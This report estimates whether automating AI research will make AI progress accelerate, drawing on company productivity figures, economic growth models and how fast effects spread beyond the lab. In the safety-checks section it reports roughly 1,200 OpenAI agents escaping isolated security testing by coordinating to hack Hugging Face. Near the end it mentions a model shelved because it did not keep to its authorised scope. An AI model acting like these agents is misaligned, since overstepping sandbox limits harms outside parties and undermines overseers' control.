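Forethought cites an analysis in which individual improvements of this kind often raised a model's performance in a particular domain by as much as five times the training compute would have, and occasionally by as much as 100 times the compute would have. Because these figures apply to particular domains, a company couldn't simply multiply them together to get a much better AI researcher.

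The fastest loops may also run out of improvements soonest. According to Ord, some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, while improving pretraining takes months and improving scaffolding can take seconds. An agent could rewrite its own scaffolding thousands of times a day, but he thinks this is very unlikely to lead to runaway progress if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues say repeatedly improving one model might be a way around long training runs, but that it is unclear how far this can go.

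The most likely pattern is therefore frequent small upgrades between less frequent new models. The upgrades would speed up the design of each new model but become less valuable as the old model approached its limits. How much they shorten the overall process depends on what share of progress still needs a new model, and no good public estimate of that share exists.

### Research that has to happen in order

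Even without long training runs, researchers often need the result of one experiment to choose the next. If designing a model takes 20 such experiments of three days each, the design takes at least 60 days, however many researchers the company has. More chips would let it explore other designs at the same time, but they wouldn't shorten this sequence.

The economist Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models miss this limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, he gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

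Trammell's solution is to add "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results, such as simulators that allow parallel tests or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. If a company can run 20 million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, doubling the 20 million adds no useful research effort.

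There are three possible outcomes after full automation:

- If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

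AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies need no training, and they can share code and experiment logs directly. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, and says that smarter AI could speed up research without more AI researchers.

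Trammell's argument is a convincing criticism of models that allow unlimited progress in five minutes. It is much less informative about where the limit lies, because hardly anyone has tried to measure it. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. This test would be fairly cheap, but a limit found on small models might not apply to research on large ones, where each experiment takes longer.

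### How much time would safety checks add?

Safety testing a new system also adds to the generation time if the company waits for the results before using the system for research. An incident described by Chan and colleagues gives good reason to wait. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on security tests in isolation, coordinated with one another and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were running inside OpenAI, so checks done only before a public release would have come too late.

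Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a system internally, and limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. This could slow progress considerably. If each generation is three times as good as the last and takes three months, adding a month of tests reduces annual improvement from 81-fold to 27-fold. If training took only a week, a month of tests would make each generation take about five times as long.

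A mandatory one-day test for every generation would rule out singular growth in Ord's model, but it would still allow up to 365 generations a year. Companies would also have a strong incentive to shorten the tests, because delays would matter most when progress was fastest and a competitor might be only one generation behind. A limit on how much capability can rise each month would be more useful for keeping the pace manageable, if regulators could measure capability well enough to enforce it.

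## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

Technical staff who use AI estimate that it makes them between 1.4 and 4 times as productive, which is probably an overestimate. The overall pace of AI progress has risen much less. It was roughly steady from 2024 to September 2026, although some evidence suggests a faster pace at one company in October.

### What the companies report about themselves

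Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. This figure counts only lines that reach production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have quoted figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because the tracing misses some lines and some of the remaining code came from other software rather than from people. But it only measures who typed the code, and an engineer may still have decided what the code should do, corrected Claude along the way and reviewed the result.

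Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The measure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

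Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Outsiders may eventually be able to check them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the 26% is up from 1% in March, but the underlying change may be smaller than it looks. The figure counts work above a cut-off, so if Claude was already close to AL4 on many kinds of work in the spring, a modest improvement could have moved many of them above it within a few months. And even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, with the rest going at its old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

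OpenAI's equivalent claim is that it now has an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set this goal a year earlier and judged for itself that it had met it. It used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. However, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, so it seems unlikely that the system usually manages several days' work without help.

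By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about the same as each researcher keeping one agent running day and night. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats the figure as a measure of how much work people hand over, not of how many researchers the agents could replace, since an agent can spend hours on something that turns out to be useless.

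According to OpenAI's report, its researchers' use of agents grew in every category of research work between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced. Researchers also asked colleagues for help less often, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI acknowledges that its supply of compute had also grown a lot, so the agents alone can't explain the increase.

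### Can AI do research when someone tests it?

Time horizons have grown quickly, from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that, according to METR estimates cited by Anthropic. Anthropic puts the current doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. But these three estimates don't show growth speeding up, since the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

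It has also become difficult to tell whether the trend is continuing. METR could only say that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Measuring a longer horizon would require longer tasks, and skilled people would have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. These tasks are also much tidier than real research.

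Some tests come closer to real research. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents could therefore measure their progress against a fixed score, which is a big advantage over a researcher who has to work out what to measure. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

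Anthropic has also tried to test models' research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

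Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so this result makes the models look better than they are. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models beat the human only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, AI would choose better about 42% of the time. The improvement between models is more meaningful than either percentage, although a judge from the same family of models may favour suggestions like its own.

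AI agents do worse when researchers judge a complete project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two projects are a very small sample, and the researchers already knew which approach they had found worthwhile. Still, a human-level AI researcher would have to pass this kind of test, and the result fits with Epoch AI's finding in November that six newer models fell short of the standard it expects of an employee.

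Chan and colleagues also mention a more favourable result, in which an automated system wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop. But they report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI can evidently do many parts of research well, but it isn't dependable enough to do the whole job.

### Are researchers actually more productive?

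In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Taken literally, a fourfold gain in productivity would be enormous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one straightforward interpretation, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work in every hour. Few respondents probably had such a demanding comparison in mind. Someone who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the usual time could easily answer "four" while forgetting the meetings, the failed experiments and the time spent waiting for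 results.

The main reason to distrust these estimates is METR's randomised trial from early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown itself is weak evidence about 2026. But the developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because the figures from Anthropic's poll are also beliefs.

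Trials like this have become harder to run. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers didn't want to work without AI, and they tended not to submit tasks where they thought it would help most. The more useful AI becomes, the more this selection leads trials to underestimate its benefits. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that such numbers are hard to interpret but that the upward trend is clear.

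### Eight times the code, but how much more research?

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

AI makes low-value work worth doing. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made a certain class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no one would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were presumably worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time. Code quality also matters, since long code can do the same job as short code and be harder to maintain. People still have to review much of what Claude writes, which Anthropic says has become a bottleneck.

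METR (2026) estimated how large the gain in research might be if code output really has risen eightfold. In its model, researchers divide their time between coding and everything else, and AI speeds up only the coding. The result depends partly on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here describes how easily more code makes up for less of the other work. If g is the speed-up in coding and s is the share of time that coding used to take, the usual formulas are:

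research uplift U = [s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

increase in code = g^σ × U^(1−σ)

The table shows which combinations give eight times as much code, assuming coding originally took half of a researcher's time. This assumption reproduces METR's figures.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3% | 2.6 times |
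| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, coding has to become extremely fast to explain the eightfold increase, because researchers would spend most of the time saved on other things. A much smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, and researchers then spend nearly all their time on code. In both cases, they achieve about three times as much.

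The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters more than σ. If they spent only a quarter of their time coding, the uplift would be about 1.6 or 1.7 for any σ between 0.5 and 3. With a σ of 1, the uplift would be fourfold only if they had spent two-thirds of their time coding. The estimate also assumes that the average line of code is as useful as before, so the true uplift is probably lower.

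Making researchers three times as productive wouldn't make AI progress three times as fast, because they would have no more compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, tripling researchers' productivity raises total effort by a factor of 3^(1/3), or about 1.4.

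### Has the overall pace changed?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best public record of the overall pace of AI progress. Its top score rose from 150 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to 167 when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since 2024 at 14 or 15 points a year, so the most recent models are at most slightly ahead of it.

Progress did speed up before that. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI believes a faster trend began in early 2024. But AI agents can't have caused a change that began about a year before Claude Code existed. Reasoning models are a more likely explanation.

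Todd also looked for signs of acceleration outside the benchmarks. The price of renting compute may have been rising, as it would if better algorithms were raising each chip's value faster than companies could add chips. AI revenue also seemed to be accelerating, mainly because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Neither sign is very specific to faster AI research, because a surge of new customers would have the same effects. Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

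Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own work. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. AI could still have made progress 50% faster, which would be a very large effect but well short of a doubling.

The company's assessments are hard to check from outside, partly because it calculates its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the institute, this version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public scores.

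A month later, METR found that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had probably doubled. This doesn't necessarily contradict the system card, which was about only the part of the speedup due to AI. More compute could explain some of the faster pace, and one fast month isn't a sustained trend. Still, METR's finding is the best evidence so far that the steady trend may be ending.

In a sceptical September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's own data show agents succeeding more often at the work researchers give them, but researchers also learn which tasks are worth handing over, which could explain the increase.

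The obvious reply to Naam is that the effects of AI may lag behind its use. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI worked fewer total hours than people did. At Anthropic, Claude still led about 1% of the work in March. New frontier models take a year or two to develop, so most of the research behind GPT-6 Astra must have happened before agents were doing much research.

The effect would also be hard to see at first. If AI doubled the productivity of research staff at the start of 2026, and labour counts for a third of research effort, total effort would rise by about 26%. If better software had been adding about 7 points a year to the index, it would then add about 9, so after six months the index would be about one point higher than otherwise. That is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the top score normally moves in larger, irregular jumps.

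The steady trend is therefore good evidence against a large speed-up before the middle of 2026, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Lags could explain the steady trend for now, but if agents are now making research much faster, the index should rise clearly above its old trend during 2027, unless growth in compute slows or improvements become harder to find.

### How close is self-sustaining acceleration?

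Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Their condition multiplies three factors:

**return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1**

The return to research, r, is estimated at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year.

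The last factor is how much the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues found that, across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles (about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

The remaining factor is the middle one, the extra research effort from one more index point. If the other two are 1 and 6.5, it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a 15% gain in research productivity per point, though the ordinary percentage is closer to 17% because the model uses logarithms. So Anthropic would meet the condition only if its research became at least 15% more productive with the switch from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

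The condition is easier to understand as a comparison between the research effort needed to gain an index point and the effort that point adds. Tripling research effort each year has brought about 7 points a year from better algorithms, so each point has required about 15% more effort than the last. If each new point also makes AI helpful enough to add 15% to research effort, that provides the increase needed for the next point, and progress can continue at the same pace without hiring anyone or buying chips. If each point adds more than 15%, progress accelerates.

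Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues assume that the uplift rose over those 16 points from nothing to the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll. This gives a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The uplift would have had to reach nearly 12-fold over the same period to meet the condition on average.

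### How firm are the 15% and the 9%?

The threshold depends heavily on how much recent progress came from algorithms. Anson Ho estimated in February 2026 that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that rate instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold drops to 7%, so the 9% would be enough.

But the tenfold estimate doesn't fit well with the rest of the calculation. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold, and the index rises 6.5 points per logarithmic unit, the index should rise by about 25 points a year. It has been rising by about 15. With threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, the same calculation gives 17 points, which is much closer.

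The index's growth therefore sets a minimum for the threshold. If research effort triples every year and better algorithms account for all 15 points of annual progress, the threshold is about 7%. The benchmark data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* are consistent with algorithms accounting for anywhere from about 20% to 90% of that progress. The threshold is 8% if their share is 90%, and 37% if it is 20%. A 9% gain would be enough only if algorithms accounted for at least about 85% of the rise in the index, which is possible but unlikely.

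Research effort could also have grown faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues mostly left out the compute that companies use to run AI for research, because they had no data on its share of spending. If effort grew fourfold a year with the same results, the threshold would be 19%.

The 9% figure is less certain than the threshold and is probably too high as an average. The table shows how it changes with other estimates of the uplift, with the uplift still spread over 16 index points.

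| Estimate of the uplift by mid-2026 | Gain in research effort per index point |
|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff poll) | 9% |
| 2.75 times (METR's example, based on code output) | 6.5% |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey) | 4.4% |
| 1.4 times (bottom of METR's survey) | 2.1% |
| 4 times, with labour as a third of research effort | 2.9% |

The correction in the last row may be the most important, because the condition concerns total research effort, including experiments, while the poll was about people's own output. The original calculation also mixes two models, since the staff were rating Mythos Preview but the 16 points come from Opus 4.8.

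Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the gain, which gives an even lower number. It treats a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. Older data on the trade-off between training and inference suggest that one index point is worth roughly 15–30% more inference compute. They multiply this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI to estimate the effect on research as a whole. If that share were a fifth, each point would add only 3–6%, and the share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. This method relies on old estimates from different sets of tasks and assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently, so it shouldn't count for much more than the staff poll.

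All these figures are averages, but whether progress starts to accelerate depends on the gain from the next index point, not the last 16. Suppose the uplift was twofold four points ago and is fourfold now. The average gain since February 2025 would still be 9% per point, but the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. No public data could show whether they have already passed it.

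Even passing it might speed up progress only temporarily, since the returns to better algorithms could fall as compute runs short or the easiest improvements are used up. In a METR note, two researchers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It is fairly safe to conclude that AI progress wasn't self-sustaining for most of 2025 and early 2026, but much less safe to assume the same about the end of 2026.

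### What the companies could publish

Better data could narrow these ranges a lot. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Most of those releases report how much AI does, such as lines of code or hours of running time, but the calculation depends on how much difference that work makes.

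To estimate the threshold, outsiders mainly need the training compute of models released since 2024 and annual research spending broken down into staff, experiments and running AI. Staff numbers would be more useful if companies separated researchers from engineers and support staff, which OpenAI's report doesn't do. Companies would also have to adjust their spending for price changes, because compute gets cheaper every year while salaries don't. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than labour. A rising share would be one sign that AI is taking over the work, although buying more chips for experiments would also raise it.

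To estimate the gain from each index point, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial that compares a more capable model with a less capable one, instead of AI with no AI. Everyone in the trial would have a reasonably good model, which would avoid the problem METR ran into. A company could randomly assign projects to its newest model or an older one and compare how long they take. A 15% difference between models one point apart would be easy to miss. But if the models were five points apart, researchers using the newer one would have to be about twice as productive to meet the threshold, and even a fairly small trial should detect a difference that large.

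## How soon would faster AI research change the wider world?

Some effects of faster AI research could reach the wider world within months, especially in software and cybersecurity, but a large rise in economic growth would probably take years longer. An AI company can use a better algorithm in its own research almost immediately, but a hospital has to wait for a product, check that it works and change how its staff do their jobs. The algorithm also may not make AI any better at the hospital's work.

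### When only AI research speeds up

AI research needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability, the ability to improve algorithms, so it could accelerate while the broad capability that other work needs grew at its old pace or more slowly. In their model, broad capability accelerates only if:

**feedback on algorithms + change in pass-through > 1**

The feedback term is the percentage increase in the rate of algorithmic progress when algorithmic efficiency is 1% higher. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates if the feedback term is above 1. Pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, and it may change as algorithms improve.

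Suppose the feedback is 1.3, but pass-through falls by 0.5% for each 1% gain in efficiency. Algorithmic progress accelerates because 1.3 is above 1, but progress in broad capability slows because the sum, 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, is below 1. By the time algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient, they are improving about eight times as fast as at the start, while broad capability is improving a quarter as fast.

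Pass-through could fall if AI became superhuman at optimising algorithms, where a computer can score every attempt, but lacked the data to learn messier work. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy, though very unevenly. They suggest, for example, that breakthroughs in computational chemistry could lead to new materials.

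A narrow acceleration might soon broaden. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system optimizing its benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. Such a model could learn a hospital's procedures on the job. AI companies also have a commercial reason to look for such a method, since most customers don't need better training algorithms. But a method that works on tests with quick, clear scores might fail where feedback takes months.

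### From more code to more software

Software is a good place to look for delays outside the laboratory because AI is already very good at the central task, writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

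| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers who adopted the tools may have been planning a busy period anyway, but Demirer and colleagues found no difference in trends before adoption. The pattern across stages is also harder to explain by such plans than the size of any one effect is.

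They attribute the pattern to the review and release work that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage, so more code does very little to make up for a lack of reviewers. With this elasticity, if code and review had equal weight in a single stage, unlimited code could raise output by at most 26%.

More releases also haven't brought more use. Since mid-2025, releases of new apps have risen on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores but changed little on SourceForge. On all four, total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen, and a growing share never reach a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell from their data whether the additional apps are poor or people need longer to find them.

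App stores also exclude the software that organisations build for themselves. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, cite this as evidence that agents are starting to change buying decisions, but add that nobody knows how much spending was involved or whether the replacements were reliable. Meanwhile, purchased software's share of US investment rose.

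Cheap code changes these decisions less than one might expect because writing code is only part of the cost of software. Malo and colleagues also count checking the software, moving data to it, hosting and maintaining it, and the expected cost of failures.

Some habits can change much faster. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask one another questions, received 986 new questions in September 2026, a fall that Malo and colleagues put at 99.1% from the 2022 level. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI didn't cause all of it. But programmers could switch to AI without a budget, a manager's approval or new equipment.

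### Adoption, revenue and output

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years, or less than 0.3% a year. Nordhaus's threshold for transformative change is 20% annual growth. Useful agents didn't exist for much of the period the executives described, so their answers are better evidence about ordinary chatbots than about human-level AI.

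Business adoption of AI is rising gradually. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau survey question. At that pace, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. But the question doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a firm whose staff occasionally draft emails with it counts the same as one that has automated a department.

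McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found faster growth among large companies. The share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

AI companies' revenue gives a very different impression. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. This is about 0.2% of US economic output, but if it tripled every year, it would be nearly 6% after three years. Revenue also leaves out much of the benefit to users. In a study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, researchers asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots, and found that consumers' benefit was substantially larger than the companies' revenue.

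AI revenue can grow rapidly even while adoption is low, because a few heavy users can pay for a lot of computation. The revenue figures are therefore good evidence that some customers find AI valuable, but only weak evidence that the whole economy is about to change.

### Chips, laboratories and permission

An AI company that speeds up its own research may have fewer chips left for customers. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half for customers, then moves half of the customers' chips to research. That gives research 50% more compute and customers 50% less. If the company's total stock doubles every seven months, as the world's stock has, customers will have as much compute as before after seven months. A company in a close race might repeat the move, but it also needs revenue to buy more chips.

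Physical work can take much longer. If a new drug takes ten years to reach patients and six of those years are spent on clinical trials, AI that finished the rest of the work instantly would still leave a six-year wait. AI could help by choosing better drugs or designing smaller trials, but a trial that tracks side effects for five years would still take at least five years.

These delays affect some uses of AI much more than others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while vaccines have to be manufactured and given to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, by contrast, attack and defence could both be as fast as the AI systems involved. Faster AI research might therefore change the balance of power, or cause serious harm, well before it produced much economic growth.

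Data centres take years to build, and local opposition can stop them altogether. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of $85 billion in US data centre projects cancelled over three years. That three-year total is less than twice what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026 alone.

Regulators can also delay AI's wider effects by requiring tests or licences. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration responded to Claude Mythos Preview with policy, despite its earlier hands-off stance. They add that even minor obstacles to deployment would slow revenue and therefore the growth of compute.

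Developers sometimes hold back their own systems. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

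Shelving one model may cause only a short delay. Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra on its own work in November. A developer can also publish what a model produces without releasing the model, as OpenAI did with its collection of mathematical proofs in October. But if developers routinely withheld models during a rapid acceleration, the public would be using systems several generations behind the best. That would slow the effect on ordinary businesses and give the developer, or a government with access, a larger advantage over everyone else.

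### Revenue, chip design and robots

AI could shorten some of these delays by earning revenue to pay for more chips, designing better chips, or helping factories produce more of them.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because they depend on manufacturing and construction.

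Robots could speed up construction. Suppose automated factories could build enough new factories and robots to double their total capacity every year. If they started at 1% of the world's present industrial capacity, they would match it in less than seven years. If each doubling took three years, they would need about 20. Both estimates assume no shortages, and growth would be slower if the robots needed scarce metals or human repairs.

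### When linked loops explode

Several feedback loops can together produce explosive growth even if none is strong enough to do so alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for this in an economy where progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research.

A simplified example with software and chips shows why. Suppose a 1% improvement in either one raises its own rate of progress by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. If only one improves, its rate of progress rises by a smaller percentage than its level, so its percentage growth slows. If both improve by 1%, the rate of progress in each rises by 1.1%, so percentage growth accelerates.

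In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their plain-language account, the same economists estimate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough to cause explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Tasks in chip research matter most, because returns there have diminished unusually slowly. Automating one of them does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods.

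The economists also simulate full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere, and simulated output becomes infinite within six years. But if the feedback is only just strong enough to pass the threshold, the economy could take many decades to reach the explosion.

These low thresholds depend on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which puts no ceiling on output. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software production. If that value held across the whole economy, the ceiling formula from Tadepalli's model implies that unlimited AI labour on 13% of tasks would raise output by at most about 20%. An estimate from software may not apply to other industries, but the difference is too large to treat 13% as a forecast.

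Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset them. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti get a much slower result from a model based on past automation. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a series of economics webinars at Princeton, they find that AI may deliver explosive growth, but that tasks still done by slowly improving humans would delay it by 75 years. The gap between six and 75 years comes largely from how the models treat these remaining tasks, so better measurements of AI research alone won't resolve the disagreement.

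### Does diffusion set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a long delay in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, adopting those products, and the slower process of changing organisations and laws so that the technology becomes productive. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors. If the same is true of AI, making research ten times faster would mostly add to the stock of inventions that people haven't yet put to use.

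The software data support this view. Autocomplete raised the amount of code by 228%, and releases rose by 10%. Agents working alongside developers raised code by 741% and releases by 20%. In both cases, each doubling of code came with only about 6% more releases. The more capable tool produced much more code but didn't make it noticeably easier to turn code into finished software.

The opposing argument is that these were tools for people, while human-level AI could also do the human work that limits how much the tools help. If human review delays a release, an AI that reviews code as well as the best engineer removes the delay. An AI manager could redesign a company's procedures, train its staff and supervise other AIs. New companies could organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from established ones that were slow to change. If their work was digital, they wouldn't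 have to rebuild any factories.

AI might even weaken some legal obstacles, because a country that feared falling behind would have a reason to relax its rules. In AI 2027, governments create special economic zones where AI systems can build a robot economy without the usual bureaucracy.

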